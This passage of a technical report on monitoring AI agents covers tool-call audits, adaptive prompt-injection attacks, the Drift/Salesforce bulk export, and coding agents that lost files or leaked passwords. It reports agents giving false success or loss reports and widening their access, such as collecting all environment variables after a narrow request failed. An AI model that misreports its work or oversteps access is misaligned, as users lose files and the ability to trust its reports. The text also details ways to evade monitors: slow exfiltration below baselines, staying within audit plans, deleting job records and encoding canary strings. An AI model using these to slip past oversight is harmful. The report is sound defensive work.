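| ActGuard | The text that prompted the call | Live GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo | Success fell from 33.9% to 0.4% | 12.5% of marked passages, on AgentDyn |

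The last column measures something different in each row. A flagged task may only need a second look, a stopped run has failed, and a wrongly hidden passage may make no difference to the result. The tests also used different agents, some of which were easier to attack than others.

Results for Progent, an earlier defence that uses written rules to limit an agent's tools and arguments, show how much the test method can matter. Sequeira and colleagues replayed only runs in which the agent had already succeeded, and wrote their own Progent rules for the AgentDyn agents. They found that Progent allowed 93.7 per cent of legitimate runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined. In live tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini with Progent completed 61 per cent of clean AgentDojo tasks but only 7 per cent of clean AgentDyn tasks. Wang and colleagues left several similar defences out of their comparison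 because the published tests differ in tasks, attack wording, models and benchmark versions.

### What a false-alarm rate means in a day's work

As with input filters, the rarer attacks are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose, using invented volumes, that a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and that 10 of these contain an attack that would succeed. At Shavit's rates, the full audit stops about 9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 40 per cent of the other 9,990 tasks, or about 4,000, so roughly one flagged task in 430 contains an attack.

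If the audit caught as many attacks but flagged only 1 per cent of benign tasks, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and one flag in 12 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be a little under 0.1 per cent.

| Version | Attacks stopped, of 10 | Benign tasks flagged | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | About 9 | About 4,000 | 1 in 430 |
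| Tools and arguments, free lookups, second review | About 9 | About 2,100 | 1 in 240 |
| Permitted tools, free lookups | About 8 | About 880 | 1 in 110 |
| Hypothetical 1% false-alarm rate | About 9 | About 100 | 1 in 12 |

Moving from the full audit to the bare tool list would let through one or two more attacks a day and avoid about 3,100 false alarms. That could be worthwhile for agents that book meeting rooms but terrible for agents that pay invoices. Input filters involve the same trade-off. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that one filter would stop none of the clean AgentDojo tasks and another would stop 69 per cent.

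Staff who check thousands of flags a day would probably also miss some of the real ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and approved or refused its actions. One request in each session was clearly dangerous, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers were not working on their own code, but one would expect refusals to decline among people who have approved 50 harmless requests in a row.

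The automated check works much like Shavit's audit. It skips tools that only read, and it receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the content that the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a two-stage version. A quick filter wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real calls by staff, and a slower review of the blocked calls cut this to 0.4 per cent. But in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the review raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

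A rate of 0.4 per cent per call cannot be compared with a rate of 40 per cent per task. If errors were independent, a task with 20 calls would have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, well above the 1 per cent in the illustration.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer denied seven of the other 720, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue. The other three denials reached a person. Anthropic's agent also looks for another route after a block, and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry instead of interrupting an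 employee, so a company can tolerate more of them.

### Live agents and attackers who adapt

A replay cannot show what an agent would have done after a block. The agent might have found another way to carry out the attacker's instruction or to finish the user's task, so a replay can overstate both how many attacks and how many user tasks the check would stop.

Shavit tried to settle this with a live pilot using GPT-5.2, on ten tasks with two injections each. The agent followed none of the 20 injections even without the audit, so the audit had nothing to stop. The 45.7 per cent figure therefore applies to an older agent that followed injections more readily. Anthropic reports a similar result from a larger test it commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models with the automated check on, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with it off.

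Those tests do not show that current agents are safe from an attacker who keeps trying. Shavit used AgentDojo's standard attack, and Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against a Claude model that was not in the test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that people in a public competition, attacking through an interactive interface, got past frontier models' defences. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating OpenAI's reviewer as a guarantee, and their own testers found ways to mislead it.

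Defences that do well against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker can adapt the attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that defences tested only on static benchmarks "should not be regarded as robust". *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically rewrites AgentDojo's attacks for each agent and defence. The rewritten attacks got through four of the five defences that had kept the fixed attack's success rate close to zero. The exception was Progent, which restricts tool calls as Shavit's audit does. Progent's result is encouraging for this approach, but Shavit did not test attacks adapted to the audit.

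Wang and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at ActGuard. One repeated the planted text many times to overwhelm the search for suspect passages, and the other told the verifier to declare the text harmless. Neither made attacks succeed more often. However, both were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would revise the text after each failure.

An attacker who knew about Shavit's audit would probably stay within the plan. About 61 per cent of the goals in the plans did not restrict the arguments. If the manager asks for a summary to go to the legal team and gives no address, a line planted by the attacker could supply a false one. The agent would then use a permitted tool at the right time, and the plan would not restrict the recipient. ActGuard and Agent-Sentry might catch this because both check where the address came from, although Sequeira and colleagues concede that a fake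 invoice that closely resembles a real one can get past their system. None of the three methods limits how much data a permitted call may move. That requires a volume threshold.

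## The Salesforce export through the Drift chat agent, 2025: signs of a bulk export

In August 2025 an intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases from Salesforce, the online service where Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps its customer records. The intruder had stolen the credentials of Drift, an AI chat agent on Cloudflare's website with a standing connection to Salesforce. The intruder did not manipulate a language model, but a hijacked agent's export would look much the same, with a trusted integration suddenly copying everything. The case is useful to anyone who monitors agents because Cloudflare (2025) published a log of the intrusion timed to the second.

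Cloudflare was one of many victims. The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident* names other security companies among them and gives Google's estimate that the campaign may have hit more than 700 organisations. The stolen credentials were OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password. The Record later reported that the intruder had access to a GitHub account at Salesloft, Drift's owner, from March to June, and took the tokens from Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The tokens were valid and the customers had approved the app. Requests made this way set off no sign-in alarms and blend into normal automation, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters Activity* (2026) explains.

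### Five days in the log

The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system at 22:14:08 UTC on 12 August, from an AWS IP address. One second later, the intruder requested a list of all objects, Salesforce's term for types of record such as accounts, contacts and support cases.

The next evening the intruder listed the objects again, looked up the structure of the case records and, at 19:33:11, ran a broad query on them. Cloudflare describes the query as theft of customer data in one passage and as reconnaissance in another. The query returned one of the larger early responses, so the intruder had probably taken some case data by then.

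Shortly after midnight on 14 August, the intruder counted the accounts, contacts and users in 20 seconds. About four hours later, the intruder queried up to 5,000 records on the history of the teams handling cases. At 11:09 the intruder confirmed that this was a live system, not a test copy, then looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. Cloudflare thinks the intruder did this to stay within those limits and avoid detection.

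Nothing happened for the next two days. On the evening of 16 August the intruder returned to count the cases, and left again.

On Sunday, 17 August, at 11:11:23, the intruder logged in from a new IP address at the hosting company DigitalOcean and counted the support cases again. At 11:11:56 the intruder started an export job in Bulk API 2.0, a Salesforce interface for moving large numbers of records. By 11:15:18 the job had exported the text of the cases, but not the attachments. The intruder deleted the job at 11:15:42.

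Cloudflare learned of the export on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it. Salesloft had cut all Drift connections to Salesforce three days earlier and posted a notice, but Cloudflare had no indication that this concerned its own data. Cloudflare mentions no earlier alarm in its account of the incident. The detection delay, the time between an action and someone responsible learning of it, was therefore six days for the export and more than ten days for the first login.

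Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support cases, and a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) reports that extortionists were still using data from the Drift thefts against the food-delivery company Grubhub in January 2026.

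### What the deletion removed

According to Salesforce's *Delete a Query Job*, deleting a job removes its stored data and description, and the job disappears from the page where administrators review bulk jobs. An administrator who checked that page at 11:16 would not have found the export job.

Salesforce keeps a separate event log. Its *Bulk API 2.0 Event Type* lists an entry for each stage of a job, including creation, completion and deletion, so deleting a job adds a line to the log. The fields cover the account, the network address, the type of record and the number of records processed. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the campaign, confirms that the intruder deleted query jobs but that the logs were unaffected. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from what it calls "residual logs", without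 specifying which ones.

The event log has a field for the size of a result in megabytes, but Salesforce does not fill it yet, so an auditor has to work from the number of records. Most of the useful security logs also require a paid add-on. ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues (2025) note in *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines*, a guide from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, that Salesforce keeps its live stream of events for only about three days. A company that watched the stream without saving it would have lost the streamed events from 17 August by the time the warning came on the 23rd.

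### When each sign appeared

Cloudflare's log contains eight signs that a monitor could look for. A hijacked agent would not produce all of them.

| Sign | First appearance (UTC) | Time before the bulk job | Would a hijacked agent produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network address | 12 August, 22:14:08 | 4 days 13 hours | Probably not |
| New client software | Not published | Unknown | Probably not |
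| Unfamiliar objects | 12 August, 22:14:09 | 4 days 13 hours | Yes |
| Counting before copying | 14 August, 00:17 | 3 days 11 hours | Perhaps |
| Query of the system's limits | 14 August, 11:09:22 | 3 days | Perhaps |
| First use of the bulk interface | 17 August, 11:11:56 | None | Yes, if it has that tool |
| Volume far above the baseline | 17 August, during the job | None | Yes |
| Deletion of the job record | 17 August, 11:15:42 | None, since the export was over | Perhaps |

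An alarm based only on data volume had very little time to work. The job took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and the whole export took less than four minutes from the login on 17 August. Software that cut the connection automatically might have stopped part of the export. A person who received an alert on a Sunday would probably have opened it after the data had gone.

The earlier signs gave more than four days' warning of the main export, but only 21 hours' warning of the broad query on 13 August. The new network address is the most useful sign because detecting it requires no judgement about what the intruder was doing. ElAhdan and colleagues note that legitimate integrations almost always run from a small, stable set of addresses, and they publish a rule that flags any login by such an account from elsewhere. Cloudflare would have needed a list of Drift's usual addresses to use this rule. A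 cruder rule that checked only the hosting company might have missed the intruder's earlier activity from AWS, because Drift also ran there, and flagged only the DigitalOcean login, 33 seconds before the job began.

Client software usually sends a name when it connects, but this is weaker evidence because a program can send any name. Cloudflare lists several names that the intruder's tools used, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". It gives a date for only one, used by a tool that tested a customer's access token against Cloudflare's own service on 9 August and got an error. The names would have looked odd beside Drift's usual one, but a more careful intruder would have copied Drift's.

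Cloudflare has not published which objects Drift normally read, so calling these objects unfamiliar is partly a guess. Many integrations list all objects when someone sets them up, but it is harder to see why a website chat agent would need the history of case teams or the total number of users.

A monitor that tracks data volume can easily miss a query that counts records, because the reply is a single number. But the intruder ran such queries routinely. Larsen and colleagues describe the same sequence at other victims, with one count each for accounts, sales opportunities, users and cases. Reporting dashboards also count records, so a count alone would be a poor reason to alert anyone.

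The signs are stronger evidence when they occur together. By 00:18 on 14 August, the Drift account had used a new address, listed every object and counted three kinds of record, all within 27 hours. A rule that flags those three events within two days would have caught the account more than three days before the bulk job. Such a rule is easy to write with hindsight, and nobody has published how many legitimate integrations would also trigger it.

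A hijacked agent would probably give less warning. If a planted instruction had redirected Drift itself, its calls would have come from Drift's usual servers and software, so the first two rows of the table would have looked normal. The monitor would have had to rely on which objects the agent read, how it read them and how much it took. An agent following a single instruction to export all cases might also skip the days of reconnaissance, leaving only the bulk job and its volume to detect.

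### Thresholds, baselines and running totals

A volume alarm needs a definition of "too much", which determines which exports it can catch. Suppose a company has 100,000 support cases. Its chat agent reads about 400 records a day, usually between 200 and 600, and another program copies all the cases into a reporting database every night.

A fixed threshold applies the same limit to every user and program, such as an alarm on any request that returns more than 10,000 records. This alarm would catch the chat agent taking all 100,000 cases in one job, but it would miss a request by the agent for 9,000 records, which is more than 20 times what it normally retrieves in a day. It would also go off every night for the reporting copy until somebody exempted the program that makes it.

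A per-identity baseline gives each account a limit based on its own history. The reporting program might have a limit of 120,000 records a day and the chat agent 1,000. The nightly copy then passes without an exemption, and the chat agent's request for 9,000 records sets off an alarm.

The new limit also applies to a whole day rather than a single request, which matters because an intruder could take the 100,000 cases in 500 requests of 200 records each. None of those requests would come near 10,000, but the daily total would pass 1,000 by the sixth request at the latest.

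An intruder could still stay under the daily limit by taking 300 records a day on top of the agent's usual 400, and would finish the export in about 11 months. A limit on the total over a longer period, say 30 days, would catch this. The agent normally reads about 12,000 records in that time, and the limit can be proportionally much closer to the average because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. If days vary independently with a standard deviation of 100 records, the 30-day total has a standard deviation of 100 × √30, or about 550. A limit of 15,000 is then more than five standard deviations above the average, but only 25 per cent above it. The slow export would cross that limit on its 11th day, after 3,300 records.

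| How the intruder takes 100,000 records | Limit of 10,000 per request | Limit of 1,000 per day | Limit of 15,000 per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bulk job | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| 500 requests of 200 records in a day | No alarm | Alarm by the 6th request | Alarm at about the 16th request |
| 300 records a day | No alarm | Probably no alarm | Alarm on about the 11th day |

Checking the 30-day total causes false alarms because real traffic does not vary independently from day to day. Suppose a marketing campaign leads the chat agent to read 200 more records a day for 20 days. No single day is near 1,000, but the 30-day total passes 15,000 on the 16th day. It stays above that until the 34th, two weeks after the campaign ends, because the busy days are still in the window. Legitimate work has then set off alarms for 19 days. In a company with 200 connected programs, if one in 20 had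 a spell like this each month, staff would have ten such cases to investigate monthly. As with checks on tool calls, nearly all the alarms would be false.

Staff would also be tempted to ignore the chat agent during those 19 days, which would make it a good time to steal data. If the company let the limit rise automatically with recent traffic, the campaign would cause less trouble, but the patient intruder's 300 records a day would gradually become part of the baseline.

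Monitoring has to total the data sent out under each credential. Cloudflare's intruder logged in four times and changed IP address before the export, so a count kept for each session or address would have restarted from zero.

Attackers do use ordinary queries to steal data. SC Media's *Icarus threat actors exploit Klue OAuth breach to steal Salesforce data* describes thefts through another company's Salesforce integration, in which scripts took the records through Salesforce's REST API, its standard interface for programs. An alarm on the first use of the bulk interface would miss these thefts, but a running total of records retrieved might catch them.

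### How published rules would have fared

Some of the rules that companies can copy would have missed the Drift export. One of ElAhdan and colleagues' rules flags large bulk downloads but exempts known integration accounts, because their scheduled data transfers cause most of the false alarms. The exemption makes sense for the campaign they designed the rule for, in which callers tricked employees into approving a fake app. But Drift was a known integration, so the rule would have ignored its export if Cloudflare had put Drift on the exempt list.

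Mandiant also added a rule for integration accounts to the guide in November 2025. Its sample setting raises an alarm when an account makes at least 50 calls and receives at least 100 megabytes within an hour. Mandiant tells users to tune the numbers, but they should probably also reconsider requiring both conditions. A bulk job can return a great many records in a few calls, so an export like the one on 17 August could exceed the size threshold many times over without reaching 50 calls. Two separate alarms would avoid this but produce more false alarms.

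A sensible rule can also fail because of small details of logging. In *Salesforce Security Use case*, forum user tv00638481 quotes a rule from Splunk, which makes log-search software. The rule adds up the rows each user processes in a day and compares the total with that user's average, which is the right kind of baseline. But it selects only events of the types API, BulkAPI and RestAPI, and Salesforce records Bulk API 2.0 jobs as BulkApi2. As quoted, the rule would have counted none of the rows in the Cloudflare job.

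Salesforce sells a tool that compares a user's API activity with that user's normal pattern. Its machine-learning model, described in Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEventStore*, scores the activity from 0 to 1, where a high score means the activity is unusual for that user. The documentation gives the example of somebody who usually downloads 10 accounts and then downloads 1,000. The score can also reflect the network, the day of the week and the client software, and the record lists how much each contributed, which helps whoever reviews the alarm. The model needs some processing time before the event appears. Salesforce calls the delay brief but gives no figure, and even a brief delay could be too long for a job that lasts three minutes.

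In 2026 Salesforce began tightening its defaults. For customers with the monitoring add-on, it is introducing a policy that requires another identity check when someone exports a report of more than 10,000 records. The policy applies to exports that a person makes on screen, so a bulk job run by a program would not trigger it. Salesforce also blocks anonymising services and addresses it considers high-risk. That could have hindered the intruder at other victims, since Larsen and colleagues list many addresses from the anonymity network Tor, but the two addresses in Cloudflare's Salesforce log belonged to ordinary hosting companies.

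A list of permitted IP addresses would have been a more direct obstacle, because Salesforce can refuse logins from any other address. Salesforce had announced that it would make such restrictions mandatory, but now only recommends them.

### Detection products for agents

Google and Microsoft have both started to sell detection designed for AI agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors that search database and access logs for suspicious actions by an agent. Five of them concern data leaving BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, or Cloud SQL, its database service. Google marks all five as previews.

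| What the agent does | Default severity |
|---|---|
| Saves BigQuery data to a table outside the organisation | High |
| Exports Cloud SQL data to storage outside the organisation | High |
| Exports Cloud SQL data to the organisation's own storage, where the public can read it | High |
| Extracts BigQuery data to outside or public storage | Low |
| Tries to reach BigQuery data behind a protected boundary | Low |

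The alerts contain much of what an investigator needs. The sample alert in Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* includes the agent's identity, the source database, the destination, the caller's address and the scope of the export, which can range from a whole database server to the result of one query. The severity ratings are less convincing. A BigQuery extraction to storage outside the organization is rated below high, so a team that responds at once only to high-severity alerts would leave it for later.

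All five detectors depend on where the data goes or on a boundary around it. A newer list from Google Cloud has the same five and still no rule based on volume. An agent would match none of the descriptions if it copied a whole customer table to private storage inside the company, or if it read the table in small pieces and sent it out in replies. The detectors also cover only agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime. Drift ran elsewhere, the data was in Salesforce, and the intruder used the agent's credentials without touching the agent, so the detectors could not have caught the Cloudflare export.

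Microsoft's Purview service, which already scored employees' behaviour for signs of insider theft, now scores agents' behaviour too. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announces a policy that applies automatically to agents on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms and raises an alert when their activity exceeds set thresholds. For other policies, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, an administrator has to add each agent, and agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies. An agent that no policy covers produces no risk signal when it sends data out. Scoring for a covered agent begins once an event such as an export has occurred, which helps an investigator but may come too late to stop a fast export.

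Microsoft's tools would have covered an outside product like Drift less fully. In November 2025 Microsoft said that its inventory included other companies' agents, but that it assigned risk levels only to agents on its own platforms.

The monitoring tool that best fits the Drift case is a Salesforce connector that Microsoft released in July 2026 for its Defender for Cloud Apps service. Clubic's *Microsoft cartographie pendant un an les attaques de ShinyHunters* reports that the connector receives Salesforce events in near real time and links each suspicious action to the app responsible and to that app's exact permissions. Analysts previously saw only the user account. The service also gives each app a risk score from 0 to 100, which companies can use in their alert rules. The connector is available only to customers with a Defender for Cloud Apps licence, which Clubic notes most French companies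 using Salesforce don't have.

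## Coding agents that misplaced files and read secrets: signs of unexpected file operations

An intruder carried out the Drift export. Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, have also lost track of files and exposed passwords with no attacker involved, while doing more or less what their users asked. In these cases there is no stolen credential or unfamiliar network address to detect, so monitoring has to focus on the file operations themselves.

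### The files that Gemini CLI moved

In July 2025 a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was comparing Anthropic's Claude Code with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in a text window. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". His account of what followed became a news story about destroyed data. AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reproduces one of the articles, and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, goes through the transcript. The sequence was roughly this:

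1. The agent could not rename the folder it was running in, so it proposed creating the new folder and moving everything there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder and treated it as successful.
3. It ran one command to move all the files, then moved the remaining subfolders separately.
4. It listed the old folder, which was now empty, and reported that this stage was complete.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched, found nothing and told him, "I have lost your data."

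The files still existed. Gupta later wrote on the project's issue page that, after a deeper search, he "did find these files in the C:\ root", the top level of his disk. The Hacker News discussion of his post, as reproduced by the news reader frontpage, ends with a comment quoting this correction. The correction spread much less widely than the original story, and the AI Incident Database entry still describes the files as permanently deleted.

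Nobody has established how the files got to C:\. One commenter suggested that the new folder existed, but not where the agent expected it. The agent had written the destination as a relative path starting with the symbol for "one level up". If the commands were running from a folder directly under C:\, one level up would be the root of the disk.

### How three moves can leave one file

In his post, Gupta blamed the loss on a real hazard, although it probably wasn't what happened to him. Windows and Linux both use one command for moving and renaming. The command moves the file into the destination if that is an existing folder, but renames the file if nothing with that name exists.

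Suppose an agent moves a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, one at a time, to a folder called "archive" that nobody has created.

| Command | Effect | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Move a.txt to archive | a.txt becomes a file named archive | archive (text of a), b.txt, c.txt |
| Move b.txt to archive | b.txt replaces that file | archive (text of b), c.txt |
| Move c.txt to archive | c.txt replaces it again | archive (text of c) |

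All three commands can report success, and two of the files are gone.

Commenters on frontpage worked out the conditions this requires. The files have to be moved one by one, because Windows and Linux both reject a single command that would send several files to one file name. Windows asks before overwriting when a person types the command, but not when a batch file runs it, while Linux overwrites without asking. A slash at the end of the destination marks it as a folder, so the command fails if the folder is missing. Gemini CLI had moved the files with a single command, and the accident would have left one file named "anuraag_xyz project", which did not appear in the agent's listings.

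The forum post *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor destroyed a user's images. The agent wrote a renaming loop for one command shell, bash, but ran it in another, zsh. The part of each new name that should have varied came out empty, so the loop gave about 883 images the same name, and each overwrote the one before. One image of about 50 kilobytes survived.

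### Seven signals and their innocent lookalikes

These accidents, the password leak that NordLayer reported, and the ways people usually steal data suggest seven signals. Each has an innocent explanation that will be correct far more often than the harmful one.

| Signal | Where to find it | Legitimate work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Many moves, renames or deletions in a short time | Operating system's file log; cloud storage log, for synced files | Refactoring (reorganising code), clearing out old build files |
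| Several files sent to one target | Agent trace, if it lists each move; otherwise the operating system | Replacing a report with its latest version |
| Destination outside the task's folder | Operating system; agent trace, after working out the full path | Temporary files, backups to another disk |
| File counts or sizes that don't match before and after | A comparison of two listings, which someone has to set up | Removing duplicates, compressing files, deleting unused code |
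| Reads of credential files | Agent trace; operating system, if it logs reads | Starting a program, migrating a database |
| An archive created just before an upload | Agent trace and operating system for the archive; network or cloud storage log for the upload | Backups, software releases, files for a support team |
| Access to a decoy file | Operating system or cloud storage log | Backups, virus scans, searches of a whole disk |

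The agent trace and the operating system's log can give very different counts. Cursor's loop was a single command, so a monitor that counted tool calls would have counted one, while the operating system carried out 883 renames. But operating systems generally record individual file operations only if an administrator has enabled this, and their logs don't include what the user asked for. An investigator therefore needs both records, matched by time and process. Cloud storage can supply missing records only for files stored there or synced to it.

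The log also has to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. *Critical Workspace Sync Failure*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a coding workspace that deleted files after a synchronisation error and logged the deletions as "The USER performed the following action". Developers who read that line tend to blame themselves. Running the agent under its own account avoids this confusion, provided the log records its actions.

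The text of a command may not be enough to tell whether its destination is outside the task's folder. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex, mostly when users had given it full access with neither the sandbox nor the automatic reviewer. In the most common version, the model tried to point HOME, the variable that names the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A command to delete "$HOME" reads the same whichever folder the variable points to, so a monitor has to look up its current value before the command runs.

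Legitimate file operations can look alarming. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a user wants an agent to reorganise a project's documentation. The plan creates four folders, then runs a series of forced moves, which overwrite existing files without confirmation. One move renames SETUP.md, and the next puts a different file at the old path. Nothing is lost in that order, but swapping the two moves would destroy the original SETUP.md. A monitor that only counts forced moves cannot distinguish the two orders. Comparing the files before and after can, because the swapped order leaves one file fewer. The user was complaining that Cursor's sandbox had blocked the moves, which for them amounted to a false alarm.

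### Default thresholds for mass operations

Microsoft documents default limits for two of its products. OneDrive, its file storage service, warns a user who deletes more than 200 synced files from a computer within a short period. Defender for Cloud Apps has a ready-made rule that raises an alert when one user downloads more than 50 files in a minute.

Both limits suit people working in a graphical interface, and they would catch only some of the accidents described here. If the Cursor user's folder had been synced, the disappearance of 883 file names would probably have set off the OneDrive warning, but a project with fewer than 200 files could vanish without triggering it. The warning also wouldn't detect files that still exist but have lost their contents, as happened to a user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment, whose post is titled *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied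 dozens of source files*. The agent's command opened each file for writing, which erased its contents, before reading the text it was supposed to edit. This affected about 54 files and reduced many to a single byte.

A proportional limit works better for small folders. *Critical Workspace Sync Failure* proposes that synchronisation should stop whenever one update would delete more than half the files in a workspace. The Cursor accident removed about 78 per cent of the files in its folder, so it would have exceeded this limit. But an agent that deleted 150 files from a project of 10,000 would stay below both this limit and OneDrive's, and a monitor can mistake the renaming of a project's main folder for the deletion of every file. Using both kinds of limit, with a baseline for each agent, would miss fewer deletions but cause more false alarms.

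Speed is a harder problem. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, another Cursor user reports that a mistaken delete command cleared a whole disk within seconds, including a terabyte of work. An alert after the 200th deletion would have come too late to save much. A monitor therefore needs to hold delete commands before they run, or the company needs a way to recover the files.

### Ten reads of a password file

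In November 2026, the network security company NordLayer reported a case that involved hardly any data and no lost files. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes the case, in which a quality assurance engineer had a coding assistant review proposed software changes. The assistant needed an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, and the project's instructions directed it to a configuration file that contained one. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

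The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service. When the assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it responded by collecting all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more credentials. Environment variables are named settings that programs inherit when they start, and they often include passwords. The assistant then wrote that it had "leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing them.

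When a model runs on someone else's servers, reading a file also sends its contents to those servers. That makes it risky to exempt read-only calls, as Shavit's revised audit and Anthropic's automated check do. The exemption is reasonable for a calendar the user has already agreed to share with the AI provider, but not for a file of production passwords.

Volume alarms would not have helped either, because ten reads of one configuration file in three weeks is very little data. A baseline might have made things worse, because by the second week reading that file was part of the assistant's normal activity.

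A more promising rule is to raise an alert whenever an agent opens any file on a list of credential files. Here the alert would have gone off in the first session, but the engineer would probably have dismissed it because the instructions told the assistant to open the file. NordLayer recommends separating sensitive credentials and storing the valuable ones in a vault, a protected store that can release one credential at a time. This also makes the alert more useful. If the GitLab token comes from the vault, a code review has no reason to open the configuration file, so even one read should be questioned.

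A log of file reads would not have shown the environment variables. The agent trace should contain the command that collected them, and a log of programs started on the computer might too. A more specific signal is a narrow request that fails and is immediately followed by a much broader one. NordLayer's second incident was similar. An employee's assistant could not reach the company's internal documentation through the official connection, so the employee asked whether a newly created access token would work, and it did. Agents often try other routes for good reasons, so a monitor should check whether the new route gives wider access than the old one.

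NordLayer sells the monitoring product that detected both incidents, and the two cases don't show how common such leaks are. Secrets also leak through published code. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, which scans code for leaked credentials, found nearly 29 million secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the rate of those by human developers. A scan of published code would have missed the NordLayer leak, though, because the passwords went to an AI provider and didn't need to enter the code.

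### Decoy files and decoy passwords

A decoy file looks valuable but has no use, like a list of invented passwords in a folder that no project refers to. Since no task requires it, a single access can justify an alert, without any threshold or baseline. False alarms come mainly from software that reads everything. A company can exempt its backup program, but not the agent it is monitoring, and an agent that searches a whole disk for a phrase will open the decoy too. One compromise is to log such a search and alert someone only if the agent opens the decoy outside such a search.

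A decoy file would fail in a case like NordLayer's. The project's instructions led the assistant straight to the real passwords, so it would have had no reason to open a fake file in another folder.

An invented password inside the real file would have worked better. The assistant would have sent it out with the others in the first session, and a monitor searching outgoing text for that exact string would have found it three weeks before the assistant reported the leak. An invented password can also be placed in an environment variable, which a decoy file can't cover. An attacker could encode the text to hide the string, as in ShadowLeak, but an assistant that leaks by accident has no reason to. The company can also raise an alert if anyone tries to log in with the invented password, which may reveal a leak that other checks missed.

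### Checking the result instead of the agent's report

Gemini CLI reported success after looking only at the folder the files had left. It later reported that the data was lost, although it said it could not search outside the project folder. Both reports were wrong because the agent had not looked in the right place. Vanlightly recounts a similar false report from an agent made by Replit, which deleted user Jason Lemkin's production database and told him it could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back.

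A true report can also go out of date. Antigravity's agent had reported that the program built successfully, but the build ran before the command that emptied the files. The NordLayer assistant's admission was accurate and worth acting on, but it came after ten sessions in which the passwords had already been sent out. An agent's statement is a reason to investigate, but the evidence has to come from the files.

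Ordinary software can gather that evidence by recording the name, size and hash of every file before a move, then comparing that record with a listing of the destination afterwards. A plain move shouldn't change the number of files, their total size or their hashes across the source and destination together. In Gupta's case, this check would have failed immediately because the expected folder wasn't there. In the Cursor case, the count would have dropped from about 1,130 to about 250.

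Counting the Antigravity files would not have revealed the damage, since none of them disappeared. The damage was visible in the file sizes and in a comparison in Git, the version-control system developers use to track changes, which showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. Software cannot treat every difference as an error, because edits are supposed to change files, but it can ask for confirmation when dozens of files shrink to almost nothing at once.

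Checks between steps can prevent the damage. The plan in *Cursor fails to use mv* joined its commands so that each would run only if the previous one had succeeded. If Gemini CLI's first command failed, joining the commands this way would have stopped the moves. If it succeeded in the wrong place, only checking the intended location would have revealed the mistake.

### Snapshots, undo and what they cannot restore

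In February 2026 a Gemini CLI user, kingarrrt, reported in *agent deletes user's .git* that the agent had deleted a .git folder while repairing a faulty configuration. Git keeps a project's history in that folder, but the user lost nothing important because the ZFS file system had been taking snapshots, which preserve its state at one moment so that someone can restore it later.

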